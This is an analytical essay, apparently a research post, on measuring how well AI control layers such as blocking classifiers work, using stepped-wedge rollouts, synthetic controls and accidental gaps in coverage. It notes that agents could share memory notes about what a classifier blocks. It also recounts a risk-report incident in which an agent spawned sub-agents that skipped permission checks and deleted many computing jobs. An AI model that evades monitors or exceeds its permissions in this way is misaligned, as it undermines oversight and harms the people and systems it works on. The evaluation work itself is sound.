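Avon and Somerset trained officers when their annual refresher fell due, rather than by lottery. Sanders and colleagues treat this timing as good as random because the due date should be unrelated to how often an officer uses force. They checked the earlier records and found that officers who trained later had used force slightly less often, but the difference was negligible. An AI lab might similarly use a maintenance schedule fixed long before the rollout, though a lottery is hardly more work and is easier to defend as random.

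Sanders and colleagues also tested for spill-over by checking whether untrained officers used less force as more of their colleagues took the course. They estimated a fall of a third of a percentage point, with a p-value of 0.96. Those figures imply a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points, which is larger than the 11.2% baseline, so the test could hardly have detected any spill-over.

In both trials, the outcomes came from the police's own reports, so training that changed only what officers wrote down would appear to have changed their behaviour. A lab that relied on staff to report their agents' misbehaviour would have the same problem.

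### Randomised trials of AI tools

In the nearest AI example, a trial in Kenya, the AI checked people's decisions, whereas a lab's monitor checks an AI's actions. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a red alert if it finds a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge the alert but can overrule it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. At each clinic, Penda randomly chose half the clinicians to get the alerts, all from the same date, so this was a parallel trial, not a stepped wedge. For the other half, the tool ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown.

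Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of the visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who saw the alerts. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study could measure common errors much better than the harm they lead to, as is also the case with precursors and catastrophes. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

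The 13% comes from the main study period, which began after clinicians had had a month to get used to the tool. In that month, the alerts cut treatment errors by only 4%, a result compatible with no effect. Judging by the silent logs, part of the reason was that clinicians who saw the alerts often didn't act on them. At first, the final alert was still red in 35–40% of visits in both groups. Penda sped up the tool, coached clinicians and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The share then fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the rest. A lab that judged a monitor on its first month might reject one that would work well once reviewers acted on its flags.

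Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a design for measuring how people's responses to an algorithm change as they keep using it. Only 51 of the 274 trials they reviewed dealt with such changes. They define four effects, illustrated here with an invented example. Suppose a lab gives its human reviewers an AI tool for catching attacks. The reviewers catch 70% of attacks without the tool, 85% the first time they use it, and 75% after a month, when they have started to ignore some of its warnings.

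- The immediate effect is +15 percentage points.
- The habituation effect, the change from first use to regular use, is −10 points.
- The global effect is the sum of the two, +5 points.
- The skilling effect is what remains when the tool is taken away. If experienced users then catch only 62%, it is −8 points.

A trial that reported only the +5 would miss both the early gain and the loss of skill, and that loss would matter a great deal if the tool ever failed. To separate the effects, Wang and Baiocchi randomly assign people to always have the tool, never have it, get it at different times, or lose it at different times. They call this design a stepped double wedge.

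The design is unsuitable for most control measures because its staggered stops would remove protection. A lab could still use it for a tool that only advises reviewers, provided that ordinary review continues. It could randomise individual reviewers, which would give it more units than randomising six divisions. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout, but Penda's changed.

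### Effects that change during the rollout

The standard model assumes that the layer works fully from its first week and equally well in every week after that. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, worked out what happens if it doesn't. The estimate of $\delta$ is then a weighted average of the effects after one week of exposure, two weeks and so on, and some of the weights can be negative. With six steps and a plausible amount of variation between divisions, their formula gives these weights:

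| Weeks with the layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

Suppose the classifier needs tuning, so it prevents no events in a division's first two weeks, then 2, 6, 10 and 10 a week. It prevents 4.7 a week on average, but applying the standard model's weights gives −1.6, which would mean that the classifier causes 1.6 extra events a week. The sign is wrong because the model partly compares divisions that have just switched with ones that switched early. The early divisions are still improving, and the model treats their improvement as a general trend, so the divisions that have just switched seem to fall behind.

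A fading effect produces the opposite error. If the classifier prevents 10 events in each of the first two weeks and then 6, 2, 0 and 0 as staff find ways round it, the average is again 4.7. The standard model would give an estimate of 11.4, which is more than the classifier prevented in any week. For a safeguard, overestimating the effect is probably the more dangerous mistake. Fading is also fairly common. In Indianapolis, officers' attitudes improved straight after the training, but many of the gains wore off.

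Kenny and colleagues recommend estimating a separate effect for each length of exposure and then averaging them. This removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. In the six-division lab, only division D reaches a sixth week with the layer, and by then no division is left without it. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) finds that the usual estimate also weights the weeks unevenly in trials that roll out several measures at once.

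The lab could instead leave each division's first week or two out of the analysis while staff tune the classifier. In a six-group example from Watson and Hooper, adding such a period cut the chance of detecting a real effect from 80% to 66%, and a longer one cut it to 49%. Most of the loss came from having fewer weeks in which some groups had the measure and others didn't. Having one group use the measure from the start and another go without it throughout raised the chance of detection back to 79%.

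An update to the AI model in mid-rollout causes a different problem, because it reaches every division on the same date, however long each has had the layer. If the new model only misbehaves more or less often, the period effect absorbs the change. But the layer may also work less well against the new model. In the standard analysis, each week's weight is proportional to the number of divisions with the layer multiplied by the number without it, so weeks 2 to 7 have weights of 5, 8, 9, 8, 5 and 0 out of 35. Suppose the layer prevents 10 events a week in each division until the end of week 4, when an update makes it useless. The estimate is then 22/35 of 10, or about 6 events a week, which is too low for the old model and too high for the new one that the lab is now running.

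The correction for exposure can make the estimate worse here. *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (Lee, Turner and Kenny, 2024) found that the standard estimate remains fairly reliable when the effect depends on the calendar date, but an analysis that assumes the effect depends on exposure can then be badly wrong, even about the sign. An analysis that assumes the effect depends on the date can go wrong in the same way when it actually depends on exposure. The lab should therefore decide before the rollout which kind of change it expects. It would be simpler to freeze the model for seven weeks or, if an update can't wait, to analyse the weeks before and after it separately.

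### Spill-over and shared infrastructure

The comparison also assumes that a division's switch does not affect the divisions still waiting. But staff in the waiting divisions may hear about the classifier and write stricter instructions for their own agents. If this reduces precursor events there from 20 a week to 16, and the covered divisions have 10, the classifier seems to prevent 6 events a week instead of 10.

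Spill-over can also make the layer look better than it is. Staff whose jobs the classifier keeps blocking might send them to a division that doesn't have it yet. If 5 events a week move from a covered division to a waiting one, the gap between their weekly counts grows by 10 even though the layer has prevented nothing. The lab can look for this by logging where each job starts and checking whether the total across all divisions has fallen.

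*Applications and implementation considerations for stepped-wedge designs in sub-Saharan Africa* reviewed 85 reports, of which only 47 described how the researchers had kept the rollout order secret beforehand. Secrecy would help an AI lab too, because a manager who knows that the classifier is coming next week might rush the riskiest jobs through first.

Shared infrastructure can leave a lab with fewer independent groups than it has divisions. If pairs of divisions run their agents on the same servers, the lab may be able to switch the classifier on only for a pair at a time. Six divisions can go in 720 orders, but three pairs can go in only six, as in Louisville. A fault on one pair's servers would also affect a third of the data. *A hybrid implementation-effectiveness study of a school-based intervention* ordered its nine schools by readiness, on the grounds that randomising the order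 "would add little to statistical inference". A lab with few groups has more reason to randomise the order, since the division that is ready first may well be the most careful one.

The lab can get more independent units by randomising something smaller, such as teams or single sessions, but that usually increases spill-over. At Penda, clinicians with and without alerts worked in the same clinics, where they could talk to each other. Clinicians without alerts made errors serious enough for a red alert at about the same rate throughout, counting only errors made before a first alert could have influenced them. This suggests that little of what their colleagues learned reached them. AI agents may share more than clinicians do. If they read and write the same memory files, an agent in a covered session could leave notes about what the classifier blocks, and an agent in an uncovered session could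 read them.

### Making some divisions wait

Researchers often defend the stepped wedge by saying that every group eventually gets the measure. According to *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials*, 13 of 31 trial reports and protocols published between 2010 and 2014 gave this reason, together with a prior belief that the treatment worked. The article argues that if it is wrong to deprive a control group of a treatment, researchers need to explain why delaying it is acceptable. Watson and Hooper add that a simpler trial could also give every group the measure, half at the start and half as soon as the study ends.

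The promise that every division will get the classifier is also made to the wrong people, because a failure would mostly hurt people outside the lab. Someone harmed in week 3 by an agent in division C does not benefit when that division gets the classifier in week 7.

The added risk from waiting depends on what the lab would have done otherwise. If it could have installed the layer everywhere in week 2, the stepped wedge adds 15 division-weeks without it, or 150,000 sessions. For a layer that halves both kinds of event, those sessions would produce about 150 extra precursor events and 0.075 extra catastrophes, or about a 1 in 13 chance of a catastrophe. If the older measures already prevent 90% of catastrophes, the chance is about 1 in 130. That is still a large risk to take for an estimate of how well the layer works against opened files.

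If the engineers can install the layer in only one division a week, choosing the order by lottery changes who waits without adding any delay. Hemming and colleagues accept that a rollout that would happen regardless of the research may justify the design, but they don't think limited resources are enough on their own. *Stepped-wedge cluster randomised controlled trials* describes another form of staggered rollout, in which researchers take one batch of groups at each step and randomly assign some to get the measure and others to serve as controls. The two sides then stay balanced over time, so a general trend can't be mistaken for an effect of the measure.

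Even if randomizing the order doesn't delay the rollout overall, it can put the division with the most dangerous access last. The lab should protect that division first and randomize the order of the other five, which still leaves 120 possible orders.

### When a lab could use the design

A stepped-wedge rollout suits a lab that is adding a new control layer to existing ones, doesn't know how much it will help, and can't install it everywhere at once. If the existing layers aren't good enough to run the agents on for another seven weeks, the lab should pause the agents in divisions still waiting for the new layer, even if this harms the study.

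The lab should also write a stopping rule before it draws the rollout order. If a division still waiting for the new layer has a serious incident, such as an agent copying secrets, the lab should end the study and turn the layer on in every division that day. If the layer causes trouble, for example by crashing the older monitor, the lab should switch it off and restore the previous protection.

Stopping early because the layer works well does little to reduce the time divisions spend without it. Suppose the lab checks its results after week 4 and, because it will check more than once, sets a strict threshold of p < 0.001. A layer that halves precursor events has slightly better than an even chance of meeting that threshold. But most of the waiting is over by then, so stopping avoids only 3 of the 21 weeks without the layer, summed across divisions.

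Hemming and colleagues' checklist has 26 items, including a diagram of the design, how the analysis handled time, any interim analyses and stopping rules, and whether an ethics committee approved the study. They want researchers to treat these rollouts as research and register them in advance, which many have failed to do. Once a lab delays a safeguard in order to learn from the delay, somebody outside the project should review the plan and have the authority to stop it, even if the lab sees the rollout as ordinary engineering that needs no such approval.

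## Synthetic controls

A lab may install a control measure in one division and only later ask whether it worked. By then it is too late to randomize the order in which divisions get the measure, as a stepped-wedge rollout requires, and there may be no single division similar enough to serve as a comparison. A synthetic control instead combines several units that don't have the measure, known as the donor pool. The analyst finds a weighted average of the donors' outcomes that closely matched the treated unit's before the measure began, then uses the same weights afterwards to estimate what would have happened in that unit without the measure.

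The method comes from economics. Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003), in *The Economic Costs of Conflict*, used it to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque Country. They compared the region with a combination of two other Spanish regions rather than with a single one. After terrorism broke out in the late 1960s, Basque GDP per person fell by about 10 percentage points relative to this combination.

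### Choosing the weights

Suppose division A of the six-division lab gets a new blocking classifier at the end of month 3, but divisions B and C don't. The table shows precursor events per 1,000 sessions. The rates are higher than in earlier examples to keep the numbers whole.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (classifier from month 4) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
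| C | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| Half B, half C | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The equally weighted average of B and C matches A's rate exactly in the first three months. In month 4 the average is 7 and A's rate is 4, so the estimated effect is −3 events per 1,000 sessions. Simpler comparisons give different estimates. A's rate fell by only 2 between months 3 and 4. In month 4, A's rate was the same as B's and 6 lower than C's.

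In general, if unit 1 has the measure and units 2 to $J+1$ are the donors, the estimated effect at time $t$ is

$$\hat\tau_t = Y_{1t} - \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_j Y_{jt}, \qquad w_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

The analyst chooses the weights $w_j$ to make the synthetic unit resemble the treated one before the measure began. The two are usually matched on past outcomes and other characteristics that predict outcomes, such as the share of sessions in which agents write code. A second set of weights determines how much each characteristic counts. One way to choose this second set is to split the data from before the measure into two periods, fit the synthetic unit on the first period under each candidate set, and keep the set that best predicts the treated unit's outcomes in the second.

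Because the weights can't be negative and must sum to one, the synthetic unit always lies within the donors' range. If A had started with 9, 10 and 11 events, no weights would have matched it, since even C had only 6, 7 and 8. This could easily happen in a lab that protects its worst division first. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, suggests matching changes instead of levels in such cases. A's rate would still have risen by 1 a month, as B's and C's did. However, changes are often noisier than levels, and Abadie advises against using the method when no acceptable match exists.

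Abadie explains why matching the past can work by modelling what each unit's outcome would be without the measure. Leaving out the characteristics that the analyst can observe, the model is

$$Y^N_{jt} = \delta_t + \lambda_t\mu_j + \varepsilon_{jt}.$$

- $\delta_t$ is a trend that affects every unit equally.
- $\lambda_t$ is a shared influence that changes over time, such as how reckless the current AI model is.
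- $\mu_j$ is how strongly that influence affects unit $j$.
- $\varepsilon_{jt}$ is noise that affects only one unit.

The standard stepped-wedge model assumes that a shared change adds the same amount in every division. Here, a reckless new AI model can cause more trouble in a division that writes code than in one that drafts marketing copy. Nobody can observe $\mu_j$ directly, but if a weighted average has tracked division A through many rises and falls, it probably responds to shared influences much as A does.

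### Cigarettes in California

The best-known early application is to Proposition 99, which California voters passed in 1988. It raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. Cigarette sales fell afterwards, but they had already been falling, and they were falling in other states too. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller estimated how much of California's decline was due to the law in *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies*.

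"Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies" estimates the effect of California's tobacco control programme by comparing the state's cigarette sales with those of a synthetic California, a weighted average of other states. The paper uses annual sales from 1970 and excludes eleven states that had adopted large tobacco programmes or tax rises of their own. Of the remaining 38, only five received any weight: Utah (33%), Nevada (23%), Montana (20%), Colorado (16%) and Connecticut (7%). In 1988, the year before the programme took effect, sales were 90 packs per person in California and 92 in the synthetic version, while the 38 states averaged 114. From 1989 to 2000, annual sales in California were almost 20 packs per person lower than in the synthetic version, a reduction of about 25%.

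Removing the eleven states probably raised the estimated effect. Earlier researchers had compared California with the rest of the country, including states that later copied its programme, and estimated a reduction of 14 packs by 1997, compared with 24 from the synthetic control. Abadie and colleagues think those states explain part of the gap, because including a donor that adopts the same measure makes the measure's effect look smaller.

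### Placebo tests

A gap opens between any unit and its synthetic version sooner or later, so analysts need to know how large a gap would arise by chance. They repeat the whole calculation for each donor, pretending that it was the one that got the measure. The usual test compares how badly the synthetic version fits after the starting date with how badly it fitted before:

$$r_j = \frac{\text{typical gap after the measure began}}{\text{typical gap before it began}}.$$

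A unit's typical gap is the root mean square of the differences between its outcomes and those of its synthetic control. Its ratio is the typical gap after treatment begins divided by the typical gap before. The p-value is the share of all $J+1$ units, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated unit's. California's average squared gap was about 130 times as large after the law as before, the largest increase among the 39 states, so the p-value is 1/39, or 0.026.

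With $J$ donors, the p-value can never be smaller than $1/(J+1)$, because the treated unit is always counted among the units with an effect at least as large as its own. In the six-division lab, five divisions can serve as donors, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the classifier eliminates precursor events. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least nineteen donors. The p-value also has its usual meaning only if every unit was equally likely to get the measure. Abadie calls this improbable for most policies, but a lab could make it true by choosing the first division at random.

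With only five donors, the lab may learn more from two other checks. One is to pretend that the measure started earlier. Abadie describes a study of the 1990 German reunification in which Austria, the United States, Japan, Switzerland and the Netherlands made up a synthetic West Germany. When the researchers moved the starting date back to 1980, the real and synthetic economies still diverged only after 1990. A gap in the early 1980s would have given them reason to distrust the later one. The other check is to drop each donor in turn and see whether the answer changes much.

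### How a good fit can mislead

A synthetic control can match a short record by luck. Suppose nineteen donors' figures are pure noise, scattered symmetrically around division A's. The probability that some set of weights reproduces A's record exactly is over 99.9% for a three-month record, about 41% for ten months, and zero for 24 months. Nineteen donors are enough for a significant result, but they also make an accidental match more likely unless the lab has a long record. AI labs may struggle to get a useful record that long, because a division's work and models can change completely within two years, which makes the older months weak evidence of how it would behave now.

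There may also be more than one set of weights that fits perfectly. Suppose the lab adds division D to the example, with 4, 5 and 6 events in the first three months and 5 in month 4. D alone matches A perfectly, and so does the average of B and C. Using D as the comparison changes the estimated effect from −3 to −1, and mixing D with that average can give any value in between. Abadie recommends favouring donors that individually resemble the treated unit, which here means D. An average of two very different divisions may stop tracking A if something affects one of them more than the other.

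Random variation also limits what the method can detect. At 20 precursor events a week, a division's weekly count has a standard deviation of about 4.5. If the synthetic version combines two such divisions with equal weights, the average gap over twelve weeks has a standard deviation of about 1.6 events a week, even if the weights are exactly right. The effect of a classifier that prevents 10 events a week would be easy to detect, but an effect of 2 events a week would be hard to distinguish from chance.

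### Results from policing

Criminologists took up the method because police departments rarely agree to randomise. In a US federal evaluation of a programme against open-air drug markets, none of the seven sites agreed to randomise. *A Synthetic Control Approach to Evaluating Place-Based Crime Interventions* (Saunders, Lundberg and colleagues, 2014) therefore uses synthetic controls to evaluate the programme's original version, in High Point, North Carolina. Police there had built cases against street dealers, then called them to a meeting, offered them help, and promised to prosecute anyone who kept selling.

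High Point ran the programme in five neighbourhoods between 2004 and 2010. For each one, Saunders and colleagues built a synthetic neighbourhood from other city blocks, matching 24 months of crime and arrest records as well as census data. The synthetic neighbourhoods also resembled the real ones in the year before those 24 months, even though the matching did not use data from that year. This makes it less likely that the match was due to chance.

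Over the following year, calls to the police fell by an average of 16% and violent crime by an average of 34% across the five areas, relative to the synthetic neighbourhoods. Of the 20 results (four outcomes in each area), 16 were reductions, but only 2 were statistically significant. The relative drop in violent crime was smaller in the raw counts, at about 18%, with violent crimes falling from 117 to 99 in the five areas and rising from 111 to 114 in the synthetic ones. When Saunders and colleagues included all the later months, the effect on violent crime was no longer significant, while drug crime was down by 54%. The programme probably reduced some kinds of crime, but the evidence is too unstable to say by how much.

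In Roanoke, Virginia, crime also fell after a neighbourhood programme, but the result was less statistically significant than simpler methods would have suggested. Those methods ignore the precision lost by weighting donors unequally. California's donor pool had 38 states, but a few had most of the weight, so by the standard formula, $1/\sum w_j^2$, the weighted average was only about as precise as a simple average of four.

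The most instructive case for AI labs is Flint, Michigan, where the choice of donors changed the result. In 2012 the state police began intensive patrols in several violent parts of the city. Violent crime then fell by 19% in the patrolled areas and by 7% elsewhere. Rydberg, McGarrell and colleagues (*A quasi-experimental synthetic control evaluation of a place-based police-directed patrol intervention*, 2018) built two synthetic versions of each patrolled area, one from blocks in Flint and one from blocks in Detroit. Both matched the area's earlier crime totals and population exactly.

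The patrols seemed to cut robberies by 24% in the comparison with Detroit donors, but seemed to have no clear effect on them in the comparison with Flint donors. In both comparisons, aggravated assaults appeared to be about 24% higher than they would have been without the patrols, according to the pooled results table. The article's text gives somewhat larger figures.

An exact match on two years of history could not rule out problems with either the Flint or the Detroit donors. Nearly a quarter of the programme's traffic stops took place outside the patrolled areas, so the Flint donors also got some of the treatment. Blocks in other patrolled areas made up between 23% and 72% of the weight in each comparison. If the patrols did reduce robberies, they would have reduced them among these donors too, hiding the effect. The Detroit donors avoided this problem, but assaults in homes rose sharply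 in Flint in early 2012 and did not in Detroit. Street patrols are unlikely to have caused that, so Rydberg and colleagues suspect that the apparent increase in assaults came from something else happening in Flint.

### What a lab could use as donors

Other divisions of the same lab are the most comparable donors because they run the same AI model and the lab can count their precursor events in the same way. An update that makes agents more reckless does not change the gap between A and its synthetic version if it affects A and its donors equally. But if A mostly writes code and its synthetic version is half customer service, an update that affects only coding agents will open a gap that the classifier did not cause. A synthetic version is therefore much more credible if it has already tracked A through several updates.

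Spill-over is the main weakness of using other divisions, as it is in a stepped-wedge rollout. If C's managers copy A's precautions and C has 8 events in month 4 instead of 10, the estimated effect shrinks from −3 to −2. If A's blocked jobs move to C and raise its rate to 12, the estimated effect grows to −4. The lab could exclude C, but the divisions most exposed to spill-over are often those most similar to A. Abadie suggests keeping such donors and working out the direction of the bias. In the German study, reunification might also have slowed growth in Austria, which had the largest weight. The true cost to West Germany would then have been larger than the estimate.

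Using other products would give the lab more donors, but they would be less suitable. An assistant that only chats with customers has no files to open without permission, so it can't produce the precursor events that the lab counts in its coding agents. Even products that produce the same kinds of events may respond differently to an update.

An earlier AI model can serve as a donor only while people are still using it, because estimating what this month would have been like without the classifier requires data that reflect everything else that happened this month. Even if the old model is still running, its users have probably changed. For example, if the staff with the hardest tasks move to the new model as soon as it comes out, the old model's precursor rate will fall, and a classifier installed on the new model at about that time will look less effective than it is.

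Other AI developers are the donors least exposed to spill-over. But each updates its models on its own schedule, so the updates don't cancel out. A developer that adopts a similar classifier also has to leave the donor pool, as eleven states did in the California study. Developers would have to agree on what to count and share the counts, and there probably aren't nineteen of them running comparable agents.

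A lab could instead split its divisions into teams, much as criminologists split cities into blocks. Rydberg and colleagues assembled 1,000 imaginary patrol areas from randomly chosen blocks and ran the placebo test on each, so the number of neighbourhoods no longer limited the p-value. A lab with 20 teams in each division could do the same. But teams in a real division share managers and servers, so one bad server could affect all of division A at once. Its effect on a random collection of teams from different divisions would mostly average out. The placebo gaps would then be too small, making the real gap look more unusual than it is.

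Every donor the lab chooses has to go without the new measure for as long as the comparison runs. This adds no risk if the lab studies a past period when the donors lacked the measure anyway. But if the lab withholds the measure to preserve its donor pool, it exposes outsiders to the same danger as a deliberately slow rollout does.

### When every unit has zero catastrophes

The method fails for catastrophes themselves if no division has ever had one. Any weights then fit the past perfectly, because every weighted average of zeros is zero. If there are still no catastrophes after the measure starts, the estimated effect is $0 - 0 = 0$, whether the measure would stop every attempt or none. The placebo test also fails, since the ratio for every unit is zero divided by zero.

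A single catastrophe would not help much. If it happened in donor division B, the estimated effect on A would be minus B's weight, which could be anything from 0 to −1 depending on which of the equally good sets of weights the analyst picked. The lab could determine the weights by matching on precursor events, but they would only show which divisions have similar rates of minor misbehaviour.

Events that do occur, but rarely, cause a different problem. If division A had one serious incident in March and no donor had any that month, no set of weights can match A's monthly record. Rydberg and colleagues had this problem with violent crime, which is rare on any one block in any one month. They grouped assaults and robberies by quarter, and matched homicides only on their two-year total. A lab could also group moderately serious incidents over longer periods, but it would learn less about how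 their number changed over time.

### Faking an estimate

Outsiders also need to know whether they can trust the analyst. Wheeler's *Faking synthetic control estimates* shows how easily someone could invent a result, using the example of thefts in Los Angeles after George Gascón, a reform-minded district attorney, took office in December 2020. Wheeler used real monthly data from 577 other police agencies and a variant of the method whose weights need not sum to one. Claude Code wrote the code and drafted the post.

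The fake takes four steps:

1. Decide what effect to report, such as a large increase in thefts.
2. Write down the counterfactual that would produce it. For an increase, this could be 80% of the thefts that really happened each month.
3. Choose weights that fit the real Los Angeles before December 2020 and the invented one afterwards. An honest analyst would use only the earlier months.
4. Publish the graph, the weights and the fit for the earlier months.

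Wheeler produced three fake estimates and one genuine one. In the table, fit is the share of variation in earlier thefts that the synthetic city reproduced.

| Estimate | Fit before December 2020 | Effect on thefts | Thefts over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake: no effect | 91% | 0.0% | +108 |
| Fake: increase | 92% | +23.2% | +46,470 |
| Fake: decrease | 87% | −19.5% | −59,662 |
| Honest | 95% | +18.0% | +37,644 |

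The honest version fits slightly better, but this wouldn't expose a faker, because readers don't know how good a fit was possible. Wheeler raised the fit of the fake increase to 97% by changing one setting. Publishing the weights wouldn't expose a faker either, because multiplying the fake weights by the real donor data gives exactly the published curve.

Wheeler does not believe the honest estimate of 18%. Measuring total thefts instead of thefts per resident reduces it to about 5%, and using only large cities as donors reduces it to around 10%. When Wheeler pretended that Gascón had taken office two years earlier, the method produced a statistically significant 4% fall in thefts, even though the district attorney hadn't changed that year. The fake results look cleaner than the real one, which gives researchers a bad incentive.

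Analysts can also mislead themselves by trying several versions of the method. *Causal Inference: The Mixtape*, a textbook, reports that trying several common versions gives up to a 14% chance of at least one result that is significant at the 5% level when there is no effect. Even with 400 earlier periods of data, the chance is still about 13%. A lab that could choose between −1 and −3 in the example with division D would be in a similar position, since both estimates come from a perfect fit.

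Wheeler took up the subject because of a dispute over whether a Philadelphia district attorney's policy of prosecuting fewer cases led to more homicides. The researcher Tom Hogan had used a synthetic control to argue that it did. Critics attributed his result to the short period of data before the policy and to other choices in the analysis. Hogan never released his data or code, so he could answer every failed replication by saying that the critics had the wrong data. Wheeler has no reason to think that anyone in the dispute made up numbers, but readers cannot check this.

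An AI lab's estimate would be even harder for outsiders to check, because labs usually don't publish their counts of precursor events, while crime figures for most American cities are public. Without those counts, outsiders couldn't apply the weights to the donor data or choose the weights again from the earlier months.

Wheeler's remedy is to register the donor pool and the method in advance, then publish the data and code. Abadie points out that analysts can also publish the weights before the measure starts. This prevents the fake, because nobody can choose weights that produce a desired result before knowing what the donors will do. A lab that can't publish its counts could give them to an outside auditor, along with the weights, before it switches the measure on.

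The auditor would need the counts for every possible donor, including those the lab rejected, and the reasons for rejecting them. The lab should also supply its code and a dated list of other changes in each division, such as model updates and new instructions. If staff began preparing for the classifier a month early, the auditor should move the start date back to before those preparations.

Fixing the weights in advance doesn't stop a lab from later changing how it counts events. In March 2024, during the period Wheeler studied, the Los Angeles police began moving to a new records system and warned that it might make crime appear to rise. Wheeler found no sign that this drove the estimate. But a lab that narrowed its definition of a precursor event in division A could produce an immediate apparent improvement. The auditor therefore needs access to the underlying session logs, to recount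 events under one definition in a sample of sessions from before and after the measure began.

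## Times and places where a safeguard was missing

Safeguards are sometimes missing by accident. A server fault switches off a classifier, or an engineer's setting exempts traffic that it should have covered. This creates a natural experiment, in which an accident or an outside rule, rather than the researcher, determined where the safeguard applied. Nobody could justify creating such a gap on purpose, but studying one that has already happened adds no risk.

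Suppose the six-division lab's classifier normally halves precursor events, from 20 a week in each division to 10, and a fault switches it off in two divisions for a week. Together, those two divisions should have about 40 events that week instead of 20, an increase too large to explain by chance. The lab would learn almost nothing about catastrophes from the outage, since it should expect only 0.02 catastrophes in 20,000 sessions.

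A gap in a safeguard's coverage is informative only if it does not depend on the risk. If a classifier crashes whenever agents send it an unusually large number of actions, the weeks without it will also be the riskiest, and it will seem more effective than it is. If managers switch it off only for jobs they consider harmless, it will seem less effective than it is.

The lab must also be able to find out afterwards what happened. Old transcripts made this possible for the break-ins described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, but some gaps leave no record. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that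 skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record.

The effects that can be measured during a gap in a safeguard also depend on who knew about the gap. If nobody knew, researchers can measure the effect of no longer blocking unsafe actions, but not the effect of no longer deterring them.

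### Anthropic's eleven-month gap

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (14 August 2026) contains the largest gap that any AI developer has described. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to block answers that would help someone build a biological weapon. The first models with this protection came out in May 2025, but until April 2026 no blocking classifier covered the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers to produce training data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the scale as roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

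A flag intended only for internal use exempted traffic from blocking and also turned off logging, so reviewers saw nothing that the classifiers would have caught. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with Claude. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that the report considers. Anthropic says in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, for instance as a red-teamer.

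Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could look back. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | none reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
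| Everything else | 62 | all 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning that the same information could serve legitimate research or a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short, whereas serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated use. thezvi doubts that it would take that long, because someone who has already solved most of the problem may be stuck on one step, and a single conversation might get them past it.

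Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low. Anthropic now says the risk at the time was low, which is one step higher.

### What the look-back rules out

The 133 million exchanges without misuse are not independent trials, because the average contractor had about 2,700 of them, and someone with no interest in weapons one day probably had none the next. It is safer to count people. By the rule of three, no misuse among 50,000 contractors gives an upper bound of 3 in 50,000, or 6 per 100,000. That is about 2,700 times as high as the bound from treating every exchange as independent, which is about 2 per 100 million exchanges. If the per-person bound applied to a service with 100 million users, as many as 6,000 people could be misusing it.

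Even the bound of 6 per 100,000 doubles if Sonnet 5 recognised only half of all cases. Sonnet 5 read what the contractors wrote, and an attacker can split a project into questions that each look innocent. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes Anthropic's plan to keep customers' data for 30 days, partly because the company had caught several attacks only by looking across many requests.

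The review of flagged red-team transcripts is also a weak point. Staff read 30 of the 378 and found nothing clearly concerning, but as many as 34 of the 378 could still be real misuse. Anthropic named red-teaming as a way in for an attacker, and the job offers good cover because red-teamers are supposed to ask for dangerous things. Reading the other 348 transcripts would take a few people a few days. At least a random sample of the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams is also worth reading, since an insider would have similar cover.

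Even a perfect look-back would show little about the classifiers. If one in 100,000 people given access to Claude would try to get help with a weapon, there is a 61% chance that none of the 50,000 contractors would try. In that case, a perfect classifier and a useless one would leave the same harmless record. The contractors also did not know about the gap, so any who wanted to build a weapon had reason to expect that the classifiers would block them and that Anthropic might investigate. The eleven months therefore measured, roughly, how often people hired to rate answers ask for weapons help when they think someone is watching. A determined attacker who knew about the gap would have behaved very differently.

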